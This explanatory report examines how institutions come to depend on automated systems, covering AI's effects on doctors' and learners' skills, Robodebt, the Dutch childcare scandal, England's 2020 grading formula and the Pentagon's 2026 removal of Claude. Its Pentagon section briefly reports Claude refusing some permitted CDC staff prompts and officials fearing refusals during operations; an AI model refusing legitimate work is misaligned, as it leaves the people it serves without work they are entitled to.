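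There is little other evidence on what happens when doctors lose a tool. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year Japanese study in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after hospitals introduced a tool, though the doctors may have improved with practice during that time. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI and diagnosis and appraised nine main studies in detail. Only the Polish study measured how doctors performed without AI after a period of using it. He concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

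### Skill that never forms

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before the tool existed. A doctor who trains with the tool from her first week may never learn to find them unaided. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes between people who use AI to apply a skill they already have and people who are still forming one. The same person can be in both positions, such as an experienced programmer learning an unfamiliar tool.

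Comparing a doctor's unaided performance with her own earlier performance can reveal the loss of a skill, but it cannot detect a failure to develop one. Suppose a trainee's unaided score rises from 20 to 50 over a year of working with AI, but would have risen to 65 without it. Her scores show no decline, and only a comparison with similar trainees who learned without AI would reveal the 15-point shortfall.

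Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, made that comparison with 52 programmers who wrote code in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python add-on for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that would write the entire solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

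The group with the assistant scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time either. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to catch an assistant's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the AI group did worse on average at every level of experience.

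Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways.

| How programmers used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
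| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Took its code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who asked the assistant to help them understand scored about as well as those who had no assistant. But they chose to use it that way, so they may already have been keener learners, and an average of two people is weak evidence. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would know after a month on the job.

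Other trials avoid some of these problems. In one that Fan reviews, Bastani and colleagues randomly gave about 1,000 high-school students one of two AI maths tutors or none. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. The students did not choose their tutor, so keenness cannot explain the difference. In another trial, Barcaui found that people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

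AI can also help people to learn. Fan describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was largest among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 25-minute workshop in which medical trainees studied ten cases to learn to recognise lung cancer on CT scans. Some trainees saw an AI, an image model rather than a language model, outline each growth, list its features and estimate the chance of cancer. When they later judged 30 new scans without AI, they got 71.0% right, against 67.8% for trainees who had learned without it. The gain is only about one scan in 30, but it is in the opposite direction to the programmers' result. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko,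 Gach and colleagues, 2025) also reports better later colonoscopies among doctors who trained with a detection tool, though it covered only six endoscopists.

A likely explanation is that the workshop showed trainees which features to look for and then left them to judge new scans, while the GPT-4 chatbot let students skip the work. A polyp detector falls between the two. It shows a trainee where to look, but before she has searched for herself, and the box on the screen doesn't show why the spot is suspicious.

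The inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial may have learned less than they should have. They had about 17 months more practice by the last phase than in the first, but their adjusted detection rate had not improved. Pedersen and colleagues cite another study in which trainees stopped improving after their first 300 colonoscopies, so the doctors in the trial may have had no room to improve. Only a comparison with trainees who never had the tool could show which explanation is right.

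Newer staff at the accounting firm had never fully learned the work, and hospitals may face the same problem later and on a larger scale. In a hypothetical unit of 20 endoscopists who all learned without AI, one of them retires each year and is replaced by a new doctor who can't work well without the tool. After ten years, half of the unit's doctors depend on the tool, although nobody's skill has declined.

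### From the doctor's skill to the hospital's dependence

A fall in doctors' skill does not by itself make a hospital dependent on the tool. For months, the Polish centres worked without theirs on some days, and patients still got complete examinations from qualified doctors. The centres' unaided detection rate of 22.4% was below the 25% minimum for screening, which they only just passed with the tool on. But these were diagnostic examinations, so that minimum may not apply.

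Hospitals that gave up these tools also seem to have lost little. The Norwegian doctors went back to working unaided with no measurable lasting harm. Zhou describes a three-month trial of the same kind of tool in her unit at Stanford, where the detection rate was 40.1% with the tool and 41.8% without it. The unit stopped using it. A polyp detector is easy to give up because the doctor using it still carries out the whole examination, so the hospital has no reason to employ fewer doctors.

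Endoscopy units also have a metric that can reveal a decline in doctors' performance, whereas the accounting firm never had one. But doctors must sometimes perform colonoscopies without the tool for the metric to serve this purpose, since otherwise it measures the combined performance of doctor and tool.

A hospital can become dependent on AI even if its doctors lose no skill. In Sweden's breast screening programme, two readers normally examine each mammogram. Sánchez reports that in a trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support cut the number of readings by 44% and raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. If a hospital adopted this system, cut its team of readers by the same 44%, and then lost the software, the remaining readers could double-read only about 56% of the usual mammograms, however skilled they were. If the missing readers were radiologists, training replacements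 would take years.

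## Robodebt and two other government systems that were withdrawn

Unlike the accounting firm's program, which had worked well for years, Australia's Robodebt scheme never worked properly, yet the government took more than four years to give it up. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the scheme wrongly claimed back welfare benefits from about 433,000 people, using a method that the government's own lawyers had questioned before the system was built. Robodebt was a simple rule whose central step was arithmetic division, not the modern AI that welfare departments have since started to use.

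The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could demand documents and testimony, made 57 recommendations. Its overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), covers the scheme from a proposal in 2014 to refunds in 2020.

### How averaging produced debts

Australians on income support declare their earnings every fortnight, and the law ties each fortnight's benefit to what they earned in that fortnight. Employers report the same earnings to the tax office, but they may give only a total for the year. Robodebt compared the two sets of figures. If they didn't match, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, asked the person to explain the difference online. Some people never replied, and others confirmed the employer's total without knowing how the department would use it. In both cases the system spread the total evenly over the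 period it covered. If a fortnight's share was too high for the benefit paid, the system raised a debt.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in a tax year, all of it in 13 fortnights of work. He spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits and truthfully declares no earnings. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so those 13 declarations look false.

The size of the debt depends on the benefit. A hypothetical benefit, for example, might pay A$500 a fortnight and fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

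| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$50 |

The system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights he was on benefit, or A$5,850 in total, although he owes nothing. The department could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,435.

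Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It goes wrong when earnings vary, as they very likely do for people who need benefits for part of the year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission, gives the example of students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year, in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation). Justice Murphy made a similar point in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021) and wrote that the flaw should have been obvious to senior officials and ministers.

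### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person, and if necessary required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers sometimes used averaging, but often the person agreed that the average matched their earnings.

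The Robodebt proposal covered 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years. Reviewing them at 20,000 a year would have taken officers 43 years, so the plan could work only if officers were hardly involved. The Royal Commission describes how the department shifted the work to the people it was investigating. A discrepancy counted as a debt unless the person disproved it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The designers left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

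The officers who remained could do less than before. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, selected by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes a summary of a whistle-blower's January 2017 allegation that officers were not allowed to compare the system's results with evidence that the person or the employer had already provided.

In September 2016 the department launched the full online system and began sending 20,000 notices a week. Its officers used to review that many files in a year. The department had not properly evaluated the pilot. Only about 40% of people in the pilot had made contact, so the department could expect to use averaging on the other 60%. The Commission concluded that the resulting debts would probably be inaccurate. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online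 system.

The software also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same job twice when two versions of an employer's name did not match. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

### Savings in the budget

In May 2015 the government announced welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Officials had calculated how much the scheme would save, and that figure then became a target. According to Canberra Daily's *Key robodebt figures front royal commission*, Andrew Whitecross of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, told the inquiry that the saving "was a goal of the process".

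Once a government has included a scheme's expected savings in its budget, cancelling the scheme looks like spending money. If next year's budget includes A$300 million from the scheme, a minister who cancels it must find that amount elsewhere or accept a larger deficit, even if the scheme has never raised any money. This exit cost is unusual because most of it comes from a forecast, whereas a hospital changing its records system has to pay to move real files. Exaggerating the savings therefore makes the scheme harder to stop.

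Senior staff seem to have felt this pressure. Karen Harfield, a general manager at the human services department, said colleagues resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more reviews (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, 2022). In 2015 and 2016 the government extended the scheme to cover five more tax years. Managers measured success by the number of reviews and the savings, and during 2016 they left staff concerns out of their briefings to the minister, according to the extracts that Self Employed Australia published.

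The expected savings eventually rose to A$4.7 billion, but the scheme delivered only A$406 million, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. That is less than 9% of the target. The Royal Commission recommended that welfare agencies write down the assumptions behind such forecasts and show them to the finance department, which could then test them.

### Five years of warnings

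In early 2015 Robodebt was only a written proposal and would have been very easy to change, and the lawyers had already identified its main fault. The scheme therefore doesn't fit Collingridge's dilemma, the problem that people know too little about a technology while it is still easy to change.

| When | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging may not fit the law | Officials leave averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet |
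| 2015 | Only about 40% of people in the pilot make contact | The human services department launches the full scheme without a proper evaluation |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, writes to the minister about wrong debts | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice concludes that averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
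| March 2019 | Government lawyers find no legal basis for the debt of a claimant who has gone to court | The department recalculates her debt as nil and seeks a higher legal opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advises that averages alone can't prove a debt | The government ends debts based only on averaging in November |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have stopped the scheme in 2017. When his office asked whether it was legal, the Department of Social Services supplied a new opinion from one of its lawyers, who thought the government could use averaging as a last resort but cited no law. The Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, and officials handed over the 2014 opinion. They said the human services department had since changed the process to let people correct the figures. The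 Royal Commission found this untrue, because the original proposal already let people correct them.

Staff at the accounting firm took the tax office's silence as proof that all was well. Robodebt also had an outside check, the Ombudsman, but officials misled him. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers used his report to answer critics for the next two years.

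People could also challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone did not prove an overpayment. The department followed their instructions in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not refer the rulings to the Department of Social Services for a possible appeal, which could have produced a more authoritative decision. First-level rulings were also not public. Someone confident enough to appeal could therefore get a debt cancelled without helping anyone else in the same position.

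### How the scheme ended and what it cost

Two claimants, Madeleine Masterton and then Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The department hoped to end Masterton's case by cancelling her debt, but its lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General for advice. His advice led the government to settle Amato's case and accept a court declaration that averaged income could not establish her debt.

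Renee Leon, who became head of the human services department in 2017, testified that she told her minister, Stuart Robert, about advice that the scheme was unlawful and that he said he would "double down" (InDaily, *Minister vowed to 'double down' on illegal robodebt*, 2023). Robert maintained that he had acted promptly to end the scheme. The Commission credited Leon with taking the first steps, in a passage that the minister Bill Shorten later read out at a press conference (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

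Shorten also read out the Commission's estimate that running the scheme and then winding it back cost about A$971 million, or A$565 million after subtracting the savings. The government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 people. In 2020 it promised refunds and cancelled the unpaid debts.

In November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, the government settled a class action for A$112 million. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. After the Royal Commission published thousands of new documents, people in the action sought to reopen the settlement. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia approved a further payment of up to A$548.5 million, including up to A$475 million in compensation. Most people in the action who had repaid an unlawful debt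 can choose between a fixed A$1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses. The new settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

Adding the new settlement to the Commission's net figure brings the cost to about A$1.1 billion. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost at more than A$2.4 billion. This larger figure is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes money the government was never entitled to keep.

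### Dependence or concealment?

The scheme may have lasted so long because the human services department had come to depend on it. The department couldn't have done 866,857 reviews by hand, and the budget was based on the assumption that it would do them. Harfield's evidence supports this explanation, as does the decision to extend the scheme to more years before anyone had shown that it worked.

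But dependence, as defined earlier, means being unable to perform a function to the required standard without the system. Robodebt itself didn't meet that standard, because the law required debts to be calculated from actual fortnightly income. The government was locked in by the savings it had promised, but it could have stopped the scheme without losing an essential service. If the department had stopped sending debt notices in January 2017, claimants would still have received their benefits on time.

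The other explanation is that officials hid a legal defect they knew about. A document sent to ministers in February 2015 warned that the scheme would need a change in the law. By early March, the draft proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. Yet the number of planned reviews hadn't changed, and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission reasoned that nobody closely involved could have believed averaging had been dropped. It also found that officials had deceived the Ombudsman.

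The courts became more receptive to this explanation as more evidence emerged. In 2021 Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and he remarked that one should usually suspect a blunder before a conspiracy. By 2026, Justice Beach had the Royal Commission's findings and thought the case for deliberate or reckless wrongdoing was especially strong from 2017 onwards, but he was approving a settlement and did not have to decide the claim.

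The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred for investigation. The investigators found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the human services department, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators found that the other four had not acted corruptly. These included Scott Morrison, who as minister took the proposal to Cabinet, and Kathryn Campbell, who headed the human services department at the time. The investigators did not refer anyone for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence.

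The order of events suggests that concealment, more than dependence on the system, explains how the scheme began. Officials removed mention of averaging from the proposal before the system existed, when they had only a forecast of savings to depend on. Concealment also did much to keep the scheme going in 2017, when the Ombudsman might otherwise have questioned its legality.

It doesn't explain everyone's behaviour, though. Many more than two people saw the pilot results, the tribunal rulings or the draft legal advice, and most of them probably had no plan to deceive anyone. They worked in a department that rewarded savings and did not welcome bad news. A pool of trained compliance officers would not have fixed this. The Royal Commission instead proposed giving the Ombudsman stronger powers to demand information and publishing the tribunal's important first-level rulings.

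### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount later. For years it treated entitlement as all or nothing. If parents received €10,000 towards childcare and had to contribute €1,000 themselves, but could prove they had paid only €900, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. People had chosen that interpretation of the law, and the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019.

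From 2013 the authority also used a risk-scoring model. Unlike Robodebt, it learned patterns from past applications, though it was far simpler than today's language models. It scored applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. For some years the score partly depended on whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory. Officials, not the model, decided whether anyone owed money or had committed fraud. They also selected many families without the model, for example by investigating all the customers of a particular childcare agency.

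Parents knew that the authority wanted money back from them, but they could not see that it had used a score to select them. Officials who opened a high-scoring file did not learn why the score was high. When parents asked for their files, the authority sometimes supplied largely blacked-out pages, and judges usually sided with the authority. In 2017 one of its senior lawyers advised it to compensate a group of wrongly treated parents, but her advice became public only in 2020.

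The authority stopped using the model that year. A parliamentary inquiry then called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. Tens of thousands of parents had suffered, and some had lost their homes. Switching off the model earlier would have changed which families officials investigated, but not how much they demanded from a family with a missing receipt. The Dutch government had to change the all-or-nothing rule as well. It had also expected its anti-fraud work to pay for itself, which gave officials a reason to keep collecting.

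### England's exam grades in 2020

In England, the government withdrew a harmful grading system within four days. It had cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to estimate each pupil's grade in each subject and rank the pupils. Teachers' estimates were generous overall, so Ofqual used a statistical formula, not modern AI, to keep results close to those of earlier years.

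For a large class, the formula took the school's recent results in the subject, adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades to pupils in rank order. If nobody at a school had earned an A in chemistry for three years, its best chemist in 2020 would probably get a B, however highly her teachers rated her work. For very small classes the formula used the teachers' grades.

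Pupils received their A-level results, which decide most university places, on Thursday 13 August. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates, and pupils protested in the streets. Scotland had abandoned a similar system on 11 August. On Monday 17 August, the government announced that pupils in England would get their teachers' grade, or the formula's grade if it was higher.

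The government could act that quickly because schools had already submitted a grade for every pupil. Universities were filling their places that week, so the government could not cancel the results and start again. If it had needed to ask teachers for estimates in August, during the school holidays, many pupils would have missed the start of term.

The teachers' grades did not meet the standard Ofqual had set, which was to keep results in line with earlier years. About 38% of A-level grades were A or A*, compared with about 28% under the formula and 25% the year before. England therefore had little fallback capacity in the strict sense, which counts only work done to the required standard. To stop using the formula, the government lowered the standard, and universities had to find room for the extra students.

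Robodebt would have been easier to stop in one respect, because the government didn't need to replace it. It could have left the debts uncollected while officers worked out which were real. Publicity can't explain the difference either, because Australian newspapers and social media were full of stories about wrong debts in the weeks around Christmas 2016, and the scheme still ran for almost three more years.

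The English pupils had the advantage of all getting their results on the same day, and each had an estimate from teachers who knew their work. Robodebt letters arrived over several years, and the debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so recipients might easily assume they had made a mistake. The English government also hadn't counted on its formula to save money, and hadn't taken money from anyone. Robodebt collected an average of about A$14 million a month in unlawful debts, so the longer ministers waited to admit that it was wrong, the more the government would have to pay back.

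## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In February 2026 the US government ordered its military to stop using Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Australia, the Netherlands and England had given up systems that treated people unfairly, but many of Claude's users considered it the best system available. Claude was also a modern AI system, unlike Robodebt or the accounting firm's program. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had six months to remove Claude and took a little over seven.

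### What Claude did in Maven

American defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. It became part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which is operated by the defence contractor Palantir. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, analysts use Maven to find and sort material such as satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then processed this material, for example to identify possible targets. Officials often used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

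In CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, a source familiar with Claude's military uses says its main task was to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and pick out patterns faster than an analyst could.

Claude could not fire a weapon. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, compares it to a chatbot that sat on top of existing software. Claude interpreted and analysed information, and people acted on it. But an officer who acts on a one-page brief relies on the model's selection of material unless someone has checked the original reports.

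For more than a year, Claude was the only language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic had met the security requirements in late 2024, before any other AI company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's research and technology, has given two reasons why its rivals took longer. In Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*, he explains that connecting a model to a classified system takes a lot of work, so he couldn't simply turn on a few others. He has also said that other AI companies were less aggressive in pursuing such customers and sending engineers to work with them.

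### The dispute over usage limits

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks without a person's authorisation. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

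Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if Anthropic's terms didn't suit it.

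The department replied that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal, and that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had raised no such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Michael also raised a practical concern, telling the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. An officer in the middle of an operation may not have time for that call. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage limits.

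Under either argument, the Pentagon could have parted quietly with Anthropic. Instead, on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used against foreign companies, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The second threat treats Claude as essential to the military, although the first treats it as a danger.

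### The question after the Venezuela raid

By then the department's leaders had known for several weeks that they had no substitute for Claude. In early January, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic later asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls the inquiry routine, but that Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access.

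Michael gave his account on a podcast in March. He said he had wondered what would happen to troops if the software went down, or refused a request, during the next operation like that one. He took the problem to Hegseth, and the discovery that the Pentagon depended so heavily on one software provider became "a whoa moment for the whole leadership".

He was speaking a week after the order against Anthropic, when the department was under pressure to justify it, so his account may make the danger look clearer than it did in January. The court record appears to describe the same episode, and it is undisputed there that Amodei told the department, before the order, that Anthropic did not object to that use of its tools. But anyone can check the main point, that the classified networks had no second model.

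Nothing had broken when the Pentagon's leaders discovered their dependence. They noticed it because a supplier asked a question, unlike the accountants, who discovered theirs after their firm switched the program off. The Pentagon's leaders could have found out a year earlier by counting the approved models, but until January they apparently had no reason to, since the one model they had was working well.

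Michael feared both an outage and a refusal, but the court record suggests that a refusal was the more realistic danger. The government did not dispute that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon or its contractor has deployed it. Anthropic also can't see what military users ask. But Claude could still refuse a request because of how Anthropic trained it, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude would not answer some of their prompts. They were using the ordinary commercial version, not the one Anthropic makes for national security work, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

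So if Anthropic had withdrawn, the copies of Claude already deployed would probably have kept working, but the Pentagon would have received no newer ones. AI advances so fast that an ageing model is a real disadvantage, though the disadvantage grows over months, which leaves time to find another supplier.

### From the order to the last day

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Department of War and other agencies that used it six months to comply. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and the same six-month limit. The US and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

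That difference in deadlines is some of the best evidence of dependence in the case. Several civilian agencies blocked Claude within days, but the Pentagon wanted to keep using it for another six months, even though its leaders considered Anthropic a threat to national security.

Outlets disagree about when the designation became formal, because it happened in stages. The BBC dates it to February, when Hegseth announced it. Military Times, carrying a Reuters report, gives 3 March, the date of his written determination. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, and CBS News puts the formal step on 5 March.

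The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then sent commanders a memo giving them 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News, which obtained a copy, dates it 6 March, while the court gives 5 March. The affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors also had 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in their defence work. Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them for mission-critical activities where "no viable alternative exists", and the unit asking for one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

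An exemption rule like this also serves as a rough survey, because Davies would learn from each application about a task that some unit believed it could not do without Claude. The survey would miss units that quietly kept using Claude, and Reuters found some.

The 180 days, counted from 6 March, ended on 2 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October a department official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". This was 220 days after the order and more than five weeks after Hegseth's six months ended.

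### What it cost to leave

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to take out one model and install another. It took longer to replace everything people had built around Claude and to get new permissions. A new model needs security approval before it can run on a classified network, and Kahn says that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying the systems that ran on Claude could also take months. Joe Saunders, who runs a company that sells security software to the government, said 12 to 18 months was possible where a new system replaces an old one.

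The department said it had finished in about seven. Saunders may have been too pessimistic, or the Pentagon may have hurried approvals it would normally take slowly. Vincent calls the migration fast-tracked. If officials did hurry, the move also brought extra risk, which will not appear in any budget.

Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said that Palantir would have to rewrite parts of the platform. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon expected to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. These agents were programs that used Claude to carry out a task in several steps. Instructions written for one model may not work as well with another.

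Some tasks went back to people. One official said staff were sometimes using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets that Claude had previously searched for them. So the department had some fallback capacity, though the reports don't show how much slower or less accurate the manual searches were. The first official thought the change was wasteful. Another senior official agreed that the developers were frustrated but said they shouldn't have relied on a single tool.

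A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were busy creating workflows with Claude. Someone would have to rebuild each new workflow later, so Claude was becoming harder to replace even after the order to remove it. Others expected the dispute to end in a deal and wanted to be able to switch back quickly. This was sensible from their position, since they might have spent months removing a system that was then restored, but their doubts about whether the order would last slowed its implementation.

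The Pentagon was also discarding, during a war, what its staff had learned about Claude's mistakes. People who have used a model for months know which answers need a second look, but a new model makes different mistakes. Kahn, who studies automation bias, worried that the risk of such bias would rise somewhat at first, because people would still be checking for Claude's errors while the replacement made others. Her worry is a prediction, but it fits the account of reliance given earlier, since how well users can check a system depends on how well they know the ways it fails.

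### Two accounts of the same months

The Pentagon's account of the phase-out comes mainly from Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic and then spoke for the department about replacing it. He made his first forecast in March, in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*. The other account comes mainly from anonymous sources, many of them contractors or former officials. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) adds a June report, though Tech Times is a weaker source than the others. The table's last entry is from a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

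| When | Michael or the department | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| March | Workflows are very similar across models and disruption is "minimal"; the Pentagon has already deployed OpenAI's models | Approvals could take months; staff are doing some of Claude's tasks in Excel |
| June | | The Pentagon is still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems |
| 10 September | About 90% has moved, and all the Maven work moved "months ago" | |
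| Week before 5 October | | Staff still use Claude for research, intelligence and operations against Iran |
| 5 October | Use of Anthropic's products "has ceased" | |
| 20 November | Claude is not in use for "war activities" or supply chain work | |

The accounts conflict most sharply over Maven. The BBC's sources said that Claude was in use days before the end, and several said it was embedded in Maven. If both statements apply to the same week, Michael was wrong in September. But the BBC did not explicitly report that Claude was still running inside Maven that week, and the sources may have been describing earlier months. Palantir could also have made another model the default in the summer while some older workflows kept using Claude. Michael would then have been right about most of the platform, though some analysts could still have been getting answers from Claude.

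The 90% is hard to interpret without knowing what he was counting. It could refer to systems, users or the volume of work, and these might give very different figures. The last tenth probably also contains the hardest cases, because people usually move the easy ones first.

Both sides had reasons to exaggerate. Michael had promised an easy transition. Many of the anonymous sources preferred Claude, and some contractors would have to pay for the change. The dates support the sources' account of the speed of the exit, because the department missed its own deadline and confirmed the end of use only when the BBC asked. Nobody has published data that would settle how disruptive the change was, such as the number of reports analysts processed each week before and after it.

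Users also disagree about the replacements. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT a lot better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. A contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which didn't allow users to build agents or connect a model to their email. A better model on the same platform might not have helped much.

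Michael's answer on 20 November also does not rule out some continued use. When CNBC asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he listed purposes for which it was not using Claude. He had earlier described Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software, as a separate, government-wide matter. One BBC source said Pentagon employees had used Mythos models throughout the dispute.

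### The courts and the contractors

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about them. The first law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California district court ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for publicly criticising the department. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal determination, to say they were "very close" to a deal.

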